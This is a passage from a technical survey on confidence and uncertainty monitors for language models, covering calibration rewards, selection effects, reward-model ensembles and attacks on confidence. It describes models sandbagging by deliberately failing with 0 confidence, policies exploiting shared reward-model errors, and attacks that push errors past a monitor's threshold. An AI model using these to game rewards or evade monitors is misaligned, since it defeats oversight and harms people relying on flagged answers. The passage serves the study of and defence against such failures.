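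A monitor's own statistics won't reveal this kind of hacking, because a model that fails on purpose and reports 0 confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its errors are very easy to flag. On BigMath, the full-weight logarithmic reward lowered accuracy by 4 points compared with correctness-only training, yet its AUROC of 0.860 was the highest of all the rewards Tan and colleagues tried there. In the hospital, the pharmacist would receive more questions, with "Unknown" in place of a draft answer that could have had a 45% chance of being right. Comparing the model's accuracy with that of a correctness-only run, separately for easy and hard questions, would expose the problem.

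### Penalties that make abstaining worthwhile

If a monitor has one fixed threshold, the model doesn't need to state a confidence at all. It can simply abstain when it isn't sure enough. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. Answering is then worth more than abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ reduces this to $p>t$. With the hospital's threshold of 0.65, a wrong answer loses 1.86 points, and with a threshold of 0.9 it loses 9. Kalai and colleagues suggest this kind of scoring for tests.

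A stated confidence amounts to taking many such tests at once. A model that writes 0.7 is in effect agreeing to answer on every test with a threshold below 0.7 and to abstain on the rest. If the test with threshold $t$ has weight $w(t)$, the total rewards are

$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Choosing $w(t)=2(1-t)$ gives $f(c)=1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c)=-c^2$, which is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions comes from some choice of $w$, apart from constants added to $f$ and $g$.

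Training on a single abstention threshold teaches the model less than training it to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. When they told the model not to abstain and asked for its confidence, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.61 and the ECE 0.31, both worse than with RLCR. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model hadn't been trained to give a number. But it shows why a developer who may want to move the threshold later should train for a stated confidence.

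### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that rewards like RLCR set accuracy and calibration against each other. Their theorem defines a model's confidence on a question as the average, over its possible responses, of some confidence score $\phi$. It assumes that the model is overconfident and that right responses tend to have higher $\phi$ than wrong ones. A training step towards accuracy then shifts probability to right responses, which raises average confidence, whereas better calibration requires lowering it. With a calibration loss $\ell$ and correctness $R$, they find that the overlap between the two gradients is

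$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

which is negative under these assumptions, so the gradients conflict.

The proof has a gap that matters for RLCR: it treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. An overconfident model can also close the gap by getting more answers right. With RLCR's penalty, being right instead of wrong at a stated confidence of $c$ saves

$$c^2-(1-c)^2=2c-1$$

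At $c=0.9$ the calibration term therefore adds 0.8 to the value of being right. The goals of accuracy and calibration agree when the model is confident and conflict only when its confidence is below 0.5, where the point for correctness outweighs the calibration term's effect as long as $k$ is at most 1. If RLCR makes an overconfident model less accurate, the theorem can't be the reason.

Ma and colleagues did measure a loss, however. Besides the GRPO run on Qwen3-8B that showed the drift in confidence, they trained the same model with RLCR and with their own method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization). In DCPO, correctness determines the updates to the reasoning and answer, while a separate reward determines the updates to the confidence. These are averages over five tests, with the model stating its confidence in every case:

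| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO with the two rewards combined | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO cut the ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, but RLCR achieved nearly all of that reduction. The two methods differ mainly in accuracy. GRPO reached 60.4% when it wasn't asked for a confidence, and compared with that, RLCR lost 4 points and DCPO lost none. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B also did worse with RLCR than with GRPO on most of the mathematics tests. The last row is the cleanest evidence that combining the rewards was harmful in this setup, because it changes only whether they are combined.

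Tan and colleagues found little loss in accuracy. With $k=1$, accuracy was 66.8% on BigMath, compared with 67.4% when rewarding correctness alone, and 40.6% on DeepMath, compared with 42.4%. Among the rewards that are safe according to their theory, the exception was one that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. For a model that is 70% sure, the penalty is 0.13 for writing 0.9 and 0.05 for writing 0.5, while the Brier penalty is 0.04 for either. That asymmetry would suit a monitor, but accuracy on DeepMath fell to 26.4%. Honest effort was still the best policy under this reward, but training did not produce it.

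Several differences in setup could explain the disagreement. Tan and colleagues' correctness-only model also wrote a confidence during training, so the comparison isolates the reward. Ma and colleagues trained their GRPO model without a stated confidence, and asking for one afterwards lowered its score by 3 points. This difference can't explain DCPO's advantage over RLCR, since both models wrote confidences in training. The tests also differ. Qwen3-8B's largest drop on the mathematics tests, from 40.0% with GRPO to 32.8% with RLCR, is on AIME24, which has only 30 questions.

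The most likely cause may be GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Damani and Tan both left out but Ma's formulas include. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, four with a confidence of 0.98 and four with 0.99. Correctness alone gives every answer the same reward, so nothing changes. RLCR gives rewards of 0.9996 and 0.9999, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of −1 and +1. Training then makes whole chains of reasoning more or less likely because of a 0.01 difference in confidence. DCPO would confine that noise to the confidence. Running RLCR on the same model with and without the division would test this explanation.

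DCPO's confidence reward is flawed too, because it isn't proper. It penalizes the absolute distance from a target that is half the group's accuracy and half the answer's own correctness. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a question and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. Writing 0.8 brings an average penalty of 0.20, while the honest 0.6 brings 0.24. Absolute distance favours the median target, which here is 0.8, so the reward encourages exaggeration. DCPO's optimality theorem assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover this reward. Exaggerating both high and low confidence can help rank right answers above wrong ones, and DCPO's AUROC was higher than RLCR's on MATH-500 and both AIME tests.

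Training accuracy first and confidence afterward works less well. The method in *Rewarding Doubt* can train confidence alone, in a model that already answers well. Damani and colleagues tested a version of this with the Brier penalty. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Ma and colleagues also got worse accuracy and calibration from off-policy training, which uses responses the current model didn't produce. Both results suggest that a model learns confidence best while learning the task.

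### Models that start with a narrow range of confidences

Even with the right reward, a model can learn only from the confidence levels it states during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also had high stated confidence.

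They show that this is hard to unlearn because the gradient on each option scales with how often the model already chooses it, as with favoured responses in RLVR. Training therefore barely changes the probability of a confidence value the model rarely writes, however good that value is. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right but writes 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. With the Brier penalty, the gradient towards 0.3 is about 0.004, whereas it would be 0.106 if the model wrote the two values equally often. With eight samples per question, 92% of groups wouldn't contain 0.3.

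When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the ECE fell but the AUROC didn't rise. The model had shifted probability among a few high values, which is enough to bring average confidence in line with average accuracy. From an easier to a harder mathematics test, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its mean confidence by only 9.7%. A monitor would gain no more from such training than from a new threshold. But when Ma and colleagues ran RLCR on the same model, also with DeepScaleR questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.609 to 0.753.

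Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace each stated confidence with the average of the success rate on that question and the correctness of the response itself. DCPO uses the same target. Wang and colleagues prove that honest confidence remains optimal under a strictly proper rule with this target, because its expected value is the true probability. CalibSFT then draws equal numbers of responses for every target value, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't imitate mistakes. Across 16 benchmarks, starting with CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination for five confidence rewards, with similar accuracy.

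Damani and colleagues had seen something similar in mathematics. Fine-tuning on 500 examples with a stronger model's analysis of the uncertainties, but no confidence scores, raised the AUROC after RLCR from 0.67 to 0.78. It also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, mostly because the model had started putting stray numbers in its answers. Adding one line to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

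### New subjects

RLCR's ranking of answers transfers to new subjects better than its calibration does. On the six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, common sense and science, the AUROC was almost as high as on HotpotQA, but the ECE was seven times as large. A developer who moves the hospital model from medicines to insurance questions, for example, will probably need a new threshold, but the model's confidence should rank answers about as well as before. Training on mathematics transferred less well, with an AUROC of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.25 on other subjects.

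Damani and colleagues offer possible reasons why RLCR transfers better than a separate classifier: the model reasons about its uncertainty in words, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves, and it can reuse what it computed while solving the problem. They don't test these explanations against each other. They also warn that results on a single dataset can mislead. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the RLVR model looked well calibrated because it always wrote confidences between 85% and 100%.

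Another of their tests needs no labels, so it is useful in a new domain. When a question has only one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers across samples should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's confidences added up to about 1 on HotpotQA and to more than 1 on other datasets, but its sums stayed closer to 1 than the RLVR model's.

### Questions without an answer key

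Some questions have several right answers, such as which diagnoses fit a set of symptoms. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) has the model list several answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. With three answers, each right answer adds a full point, but each answer's penalty counts for only a third, so $k$ is effectively one third and the model can't raise its reward by deliberately answering wrongly. On medical cases, this gave 0.77 correct diagnoses per list, compared with 0.65 from sampling a single-answer RLCR model three times. But the first diagnosis was right less often, in 43% of cases instead of 55%. The method still needs a reference list to check the answers against.

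Grading against an answer key can also count an honest response as wrong. When a HotpotQA question is missing both relevant passages, "there isn't enough information" is true, but it doesn't match the key, so it is graded as incorrect. RLCR then trains the model to give that response a confidence near 0. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should instead learn to give it full confidence.

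For essays or advice there may be no key at all, and a developer has to use a judge, usually another language model. Tan and colleagues describe LoVeC, a method for long answers in which the model adds a confidence to each sentence and earns a logarithmic score based on whether a judge finds the sentence factual. A proper scoring rule then makes the model honest about the judge's verdict. If the judge accepts true claims with probability $s$ and false ones with probability $e$, the best confidence for a claim that is true with probability $p$ is

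$$c=sp+e(1-p)$$

With $s=0.95$ and $e=0.2$, a claim that is 30% likely to be true gets 0.43 and one that is 90% likely gets 0.88. The scale is off but the order is right, and a small set of claims checked by experts would be enough to correct the scale. The order fails when some falsehoods fool the judge more than others. If a popular misconception has a 20% chance of being true, but the judge would accept it 80% of the time if it were false, it gets 0.83. A claim with an 80% chance of being true, which the judge would accept only 20% of the time if it were false, gets 0.80. If the reward also gives a point for each claim the judge accepts, as RLCR does for right answers, the model has a reason to choose the misconception.

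## What happens when outputs are selected by an uncertainty score?

Selection can weaken a monitor without any training. If the hospital service drafts sixteen answers to each question and passes on only the highest-scoring one, the monitor receives an unusual set of answers, whose scores are high partly because the answers are good and partly by luck.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The score then has a variance of 2. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the highest of 16 scores averages $1.77\times\sqrt2$, or about 2.5. Quality and noise contribute equally to the variance, so the winner's expected quality is only half of that, about 1.25, and the other half is noise.

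*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula, for systems that repeatedly keep whichever change to themselves measured best. The winner's score overstates its quality by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $\kappa_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, and $h^2$ is the share of the variance that comes from true quality. Scoring the winner again with a second signal, whose noise is independent of the first, gives 1.25 on average in the example. So one remedy is to select with one signal and monitor with another.

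Heavy-tailed noise makes selection much worse. Suppose one candidate in a hundred also gets a spurious bonus to its score, and the bonuses are so large and varied that the candidate with the largest bonus is always selected. Whenever a sample contains a bonus, the selected candidate has an expected quality of 0, the same as one picked at random.

| Candidates | Winner's score, normal noise | Winner's quality, normal noise | Winner's quality, with rare bonuses |
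|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.15 |

With normal noise, more candidates always help. With rare bonuses, they help at first and then undo nearly all the gain.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed noise brings accuracy back to the base rate, as in the earlier threshold example, whenever the noise is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. They sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, which is reassuring, but they say real errors probably aren't independent of quality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that for one class of heavy tails the winning score can grow only as a power of $\log N$, though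 this doesn't limit how much of that score is noise.

### Picking the most confident answer

Keeping the best-scoring of $N$ outputs is called best-of-N selection. Kang and colleagues tested it with self-certainty, which measures how peaked the model's next-token distributions are, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Test | First usable answer | Most self-certain of 8 | Most self-certain of 64 | Majority vote of 64 |
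|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.1% | 87.3% | 88.9% | 91.0% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.1% | 54.6% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 42.9% | 45.4% | 45.8% | 50.4% |

Selecting by confidence raises accuracy, but most of the gain comes from the first eight samples, and a simple majority vote does better. The other confidence measures Kang and colleagues tried, including entropy and perplexity, levelled off or got worse after 16 samples on another mathematics test. They also removed responses without a usable answer before selecting, because perplexity tends to rate such responses as confident when many of them repeat the same text. Essays and advice have no final answer to check for, so this filter couldn't be used there.

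One of their voting rules groups the samples by answer and picks the answer with the highest average self-certainty. On MATH, this got 46.9% right with 8 samples but only 32.9% with 64, well below the accuracy of a single answer. Accuracy probably fell because larger samples contain more answers that appear only once, and such an answer can win with one lucky score, while an answer that appears thirty times has a stable average. Their best rule combines confidence with counting by ranking the $N$ samples by self-certainty and giving the sample at rank $r$ a weight of $(N-r+1)^p$ in the vote. With $p=1.2$ and 64 samples, it reached 64.1% on MATH, slightly above the majority vote.

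A signal can have a good AUROC and still be bad at choosing between answers to one question, because much of its AUROC may come from separating easy questions from hard ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) measured both abilities in an activation probe. For answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 on Qwen3-14B and 0.637 on a Ministral model, which is 0.07 to 0.24 below its overall AUROC, depending on the dataset. Picking the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as majority voting.

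### Voting among the confident answers

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepConf, a method that filters sampled traces by confidence before a vote. A trace is a full chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. A trace with one serious mistake can still have high average confidence, so DeepConf measures confidence over parts of the trace, such as the least confident passages or the last 2,048 tokens. It then keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of the traces and weights their votes by confidence.

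Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces for each problem, drew 512 of them at a time, and averaged the results over 64 draws. These are some of their results on mathematics competitions from 2025, with confidence measured over the last 2,048 tokens:

| Model and test | Single trace | Majority vote of 512 | Vote among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
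| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO | 78.0% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The filter helped DeepSeek-8B a lot and sometimes hurt the larger models. HMMT has only 30 problems, so the biggest gain amounts to about four problems and the biggest loss to about one. Fu and colleagues warn that keeping very few traces is risky when a model is biased towards a wrong answer. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that, with 128 traces per question, similar filters barely changed the majority vote unless they kept only 10% of the traces.

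These accuracies don't show what happens to a monitor that uses agreement among the remaining traces. Suppose 55% of the traces for a question reach the same wrong answer, the rest reach the right one, and the wrong traces' confidence is half a standard deviation higher on average. If the filter keeps the most confident tenth, about 75% of the remaining traces reach the wrong answer. A monitor that flags questions with less than 65% agreement would catch this error before filtering but miss it afterwards.

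### What 85% confidence means after selection

The winner's curse doesn't by itself make a calibrated score wrong. In the example with normal noise, labelled data would show that outputs scoring 2.5 have an average quality of 1.25. That would also hold for winners, because the losing scores carry no information about the winner's quality. But when all the candidates answer the same question, they share its difficulty, so the losing scores do help predict the winner's quality.

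Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. A verifier scores the answers as follows:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that score above 90% | 50% | 1% |
| Answers that score 80–90% | 20% | 5% |
| Accuracy of answers that score 80–90% | 98% | 70% |

Four in five single answers in the 80–90% band come from easy questions, so about 92% of the answers in the band are correct. When the highest-scoring of 32 answers is selected instead, an easy question will almost certainly have at least one candidate above 90%, so a selected answer in the 80–90% band nearly always comes from a hard question. Accuracy in the band drops to 70%, although the verifier scores each answer as before.

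Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, measured this effect with a 9-billion-parameter verifier. Among single responses with 80–90% confidence, 92% were right, compared with 78% of the winners of best-of-32 selection in the same band. They repeated the test with many combinations of answering model and verifier, after calibrating each verifier on single responses. With 16 candidates, confidence in the selected responses was too high in 111 of 113 combinations. They also proved that accuracy at a given score can't improve as candidates are added if easier questions produce higher scores and answers with the same score are at least as likely to be right on easier questions.

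Selection also invalidates thresholds that someone has tested carefully. Zhuang and colleagues chose thresholds meant to keep the error rate among released answers below 5%, first using single responses and then using winners. These are the error rates for best-of-32 selection on new datasets:

| Verifier | Threshold chosen on single responses | Threshold chosen on winners |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 10.1% | 3.5–4.3% |
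| 9 billion parameters | 9.3% | 3.5–4.3% |
| 27 billion parameters | 7.6% | 3.5–4.3% |

The last column gives the range for all three verifiers. The largest verifier did best with the ordinary threshold but still missed the target by half.

The scores of the rejected candidates can help correct the score of the selected one. Zhuang and colleagues took all responses that scored 80–90%, selected or not, and split them into three groups by the average score of the other candidates for the same question. Accuracy was 75.6% in the group with the lowest competing scores, 93.4% in the middle group and 98.3% in the highest. They then fitted a correction that uses the selected response's confidence, the average score of all candidates and the number of candidates. On new datasets, this reduced overconfidence from as much as 14.6 points to at most 0.3. A system that deletes the rejected candidates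 loses the information this correction needs. How well the correction works also depends on the kind of question, and across all the systems they tested, such corrections left up to 6.1 points of overconfidence on unfamiliar data.

Escalation also selects by uncertainty, because the second stage receives only questions on which the first stage was unsure. On a set of difficult decisions in Chinese, the target error rate was 5%, but with ordinary thresholds more than 27% of the second-stage answers released from the 4-billion-parameter model were wrong. When Zhuang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each stage, the system released no second-stage answers.

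### Training on the answers that pass

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on its own answers, and selection can then change the model itself. Training on exact samples from a model $\pi$ doesn't push its confidence in any particular direction, because the average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

A filter removes this balance. Let $w(y)$ be 1 for answers that the developer keeps and 0 for the rest. The average gradient, with the filter held fixed, is now

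$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[w(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\nabla\sum_y w(y)\pi(y)$$

The sum on the right is the probability that an answer passes the filter. Fine-tuning on confident answers therefore acts like reinforcement learning that rewards confidence, whether or not the answer is correct.

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran five rounds in which Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions and was then trained on its answers. Without any filter, accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions stayed near 57%, and AUROC fell only from 0.711 to 0.704. But the accuracy of the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. If a monitor had released only those answers, 20% of them would have been wrong instead of 13%, so AUROC can stay nearly stable while the most confident answers become less accurate.

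That run had no filter, and Sumit and colleagues traced its extra confidence to training on every answer twice and to a sampling setting that never picks unlikely tokens. When they trained once on exact samples, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat, as the equation predicts.

Sumit and colleagues then tried a filter that kept the more confident half of the answers in each round. A model that started out calibrated ended up 4.6 points overconfident, while a model trained on a random half was 0.3 points underconfident. AUROC was about the same for both, at 0.725 and 0.721, so the filter seems to have raised confidence overall without making it worse at separating correct from incorrect answers. However, the filtered result comes from a single run, and they call it a warning.

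The scale could be corrected without labels by choosing, after each round, the temperature that returned the model's average entropy on a set of questions to its calibrated starting value. For all but one of the training variants, this brought the calibration error to within 0.01 of what a temperature fitted on labelled answers achieved.

### Disagreement among reward models

Best-of-N and RLHF often select outputs by a reward model's score, which has errors. Developers can train several reward models and use their disagreement to monitor the model they are optimizing. If the reward models agree on ordinary outputs but not on a new one, at least one of them is probably wrong about the new one. Developers usually lower the reward for that output automatically, because a person couldn't review millions of training samples.

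Two common penalties replace the average of the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ with the lowest score, $\min_i R_i$, or with

$$\bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

which subtracts a multiple of their variance from their mean $\bar R$. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both come from one formula:

$$\tilde R=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

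A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score. Keeping only the first two terms of the formula's expansion gives the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. Three invented responses show how the rules differ:

| Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Variance penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ | Full formula, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
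| 2.5 from all five | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 from all five, wrongly | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The mean ranks the first response above the second because one reward model overrates the first, and the other three rules reverse that order. The variance penalty overcorrects, giving the first response a score below the lowest that any reward model gave it. None of the rules corrects the third response's score, because all five reward models make the same mistake.

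Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the two common penalties on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment and labelled the training data for five small reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. In the main comparison, they gave a quarter of the training pairs the wrong label to imitate disagreement among people. They used the five models to pick the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses. When they selected by the mean of the five scores, the gold score eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. It did not fall when they used either penalty.

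Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The penalties alone only reduced the problem, but adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 ended it. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the model improved much less.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the reward models during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the reward was the models' mean score, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. Rising disagreement is thus a useful warning sign while nobody is optimizing against it. Once disagreement is part of the reward, a low value may mean that the model being trained has stopped exploiting errors, or that it has moved to errors that all the reward models share.

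### Shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors in reward models trained on human judgments. They trained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each five times as a reward model, to compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. All the reward models of one size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best.

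When summaries were selected using the largest reward models, a larger evaluation model rated the selected summary above an unselected one in 85.3% of cases for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble with separate pretraining. Separate pretraining also worked best under reinforcement learning, but the trained models still learned tricks that every reward model scored highly. An assistant began to write about half of its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for overall quality, and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

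The calculation for normal noise shows why adding reward models to an ensemble helps only up to a point. Suppose the models share half of their noise variance, and the output with the highest average score is chosen from 16. Its expected quality is 1.25 with one reward model, 1.40 with five and 1.44 with infinitely many. If all the noise were independent, five would already give 1.61. The spread among the scores measures only the independent half of the noise. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for training with a KL penalty in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As the ensemble grows, the outcome approaches that of a perfect reward if the errors average out to zero, but reward gaming persists if the reward models share errors.

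Recent work combines disagreement with other signals. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also discounts rewards on which human annotators disagreed, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward gaming. The experiments used simple decision tasks and simulated robots, so they don't show how well the method would work on a language model.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty that needs no ensemble. It subtracts a multiple of

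$$\sqrt{h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h}$$

where $h$ is a list of numbers that describes the response inside the reward model, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of those numbers over outputs from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is large for responses unlike those earlier outputs, even if every reward model would have approved of them. It may also discourage improvements that are merely new. And the list-writing assistant could escape it, because lists were already fairly common. No single list would look unusual, only the number of them, and a monitor that scores one response at a time can't count.

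## Can an attacker change the confidence without changing the answer?

Selecting the most confident output favours outputs whose confidence is too high by chance, and an attacker can cause such errors deliberately. Experiments on image classifiers and language models show that confidence can change substantially while the answer stays the same.

An attack's reach depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who controls the input can alter one question or image at a time. Someone who can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every question, affects all users at once. Someone who controls the training data or the weights can plant a change that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input.

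An attacker can make wrong answers look certain, which *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls an over-confidence attack, or make right answers look uncertain, which is an under-confidence attack. An under-confidence attack doesn't require knowing which answers are right, because the attacker can raise the uncertainty of every answer. An attacker can also give all answers about the same confidence. An accuracy test detects none of these attacks, because the number of right answers doesn't change.

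### Aiming at the threshold

In the hospital example with an AUROC of 0.80, the model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the monitor flags 127 of those errors. Suppose an attacker lifts some of the flagged errors to just above the threshold and leaves everything else alone:

| Flagged errors lifted | Accuracy of the model | AUROC | Errors released | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
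| None | 80% | 0.80 | 73 | 10% |
| 20 | 80% | 0.79 | 93 | 13% |
| All 127 | 80% | 0.71 | 200 | 24% |

In the last row, the monitor catches no errors, so the pharmacist spends all the review time on right answers. Its AUROC is still 0.71, which would look ordinary for a monitor. The ward would be better off without it, because releasing every answer would lower the error rate among released answers to 20%.

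Confidence drift caused by training is easier to detect than an attack. Training changes the model's confidence on the developer's test questions as well as on everyone else's, so a fresh labelled sample can reveal the drift. An attacker changes only the inputs they choose, so recalibrating on clean questions produces the same correction as before and the attack still works.

### Image classifiers

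Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked networks that label photographs, using the 50,000 validation images from the standard ImageNet collection. Tiny changes to the pixels lowered the networks' confidence in right labels and raised it in wrong ones, without changing the labels they predicted. In one version the attacker had access to the network itself, and in the other the attacker could see only its predicted labels and worked with stand-in networks. Both versions require knowing which predictions are right, though a more accurate model could supply that.

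The metric is the error rate among a network's most confident predictions, averaged over every possible cut-off. If confidence were random, this average would equal the network's overall error rate. The size given for each change below is the most that any colour value could move, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | ResNet50 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate, before and after | 24.0% | 22.3% |
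| Average over cut-offs, no attack | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Attacker sees only labels, change of 0.005 | 43.7% | 18.5% |
| Attacker sees only labels, change of 0.05 | 45.7% | 30.1% |
| Attacker has the network, change of 0.005 | 55.5% | 55.3% |

The average is highest when a network ranks every error above every right answer. For a network with error rate $e$, this maximum is $e(1+\ln\frac1e)$. It is 55.8% for EfficientNetB0, so the strongest attack did almost as much damage as possible. Nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

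Averaging the confidence of several networks helped. When an attacker who saw only labels made a change of 0.005, the average rose to 27.9% for five ResNet50s together, compared with 43.7% for one. Larger ensembles resisted the attack better. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, gave no significant protection, perhaps because it teaches the network to keep its label, and this attack doesn't try to change the label.

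Obadinma (2024) found in *Calibration Attacks* that a small number of queries could badly skew the confidence of both convolutional and attention-based classifiers. Recalibration and a range of defences, some designed for these attacks, still left significant weaknesses. A variant that assigns each input a random confidence does less harm, but *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* notes that it is harder to detect because the spread of confidences looks more natural.

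Attacks can also defeat a monitor meant to reject unfamiliar inputs. After an attack in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), an adversarially trained ensemble was more than 90% confident about an image of a kind it had not been trained on. But on one dataset, a larger change to the images made an ordinary ensemble less confident.

### Models that answer questions about images

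An attack on a language model has to preserve a whole written answer rather than a classifier's single label. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered images to change a model's confidence while keeping every character of its answer the same. They attacked four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma-3-12B, on three datasets of questions about images. Seven confidence signals, including token probability and several activation probes, had median AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack. Afterwards the median was at most 0.09 for every model and dataset, so wrong answers nearly always received higher confidence scores than right ones.

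Those figures assume an attacker who has the model's weights and knows which answers are right. An attacker who doesn't know which answers are right can instead lower the model's confidence where it was high and raise it where it was low. For the two signals tested this way, AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. If the original confidence is the attacker's only clue, the most they can do is reverse the ranking, which turns an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20, so a more accurate monitor also lets this attacker do more damage.

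Attacks can damage a working monitor in the way the hospital example describes. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, the monitor let through up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. On one dataset where half of the answers were right, the accuracy of released answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. Even at the models' natural error rates, the system did worse than releasing every answer.

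One might expect the answer's text to limit how far confidence can move. The pairs of right and wrong answers behind AUROC split into those with the same text and those with different texts:

$$A=w\,A_{\text{same}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

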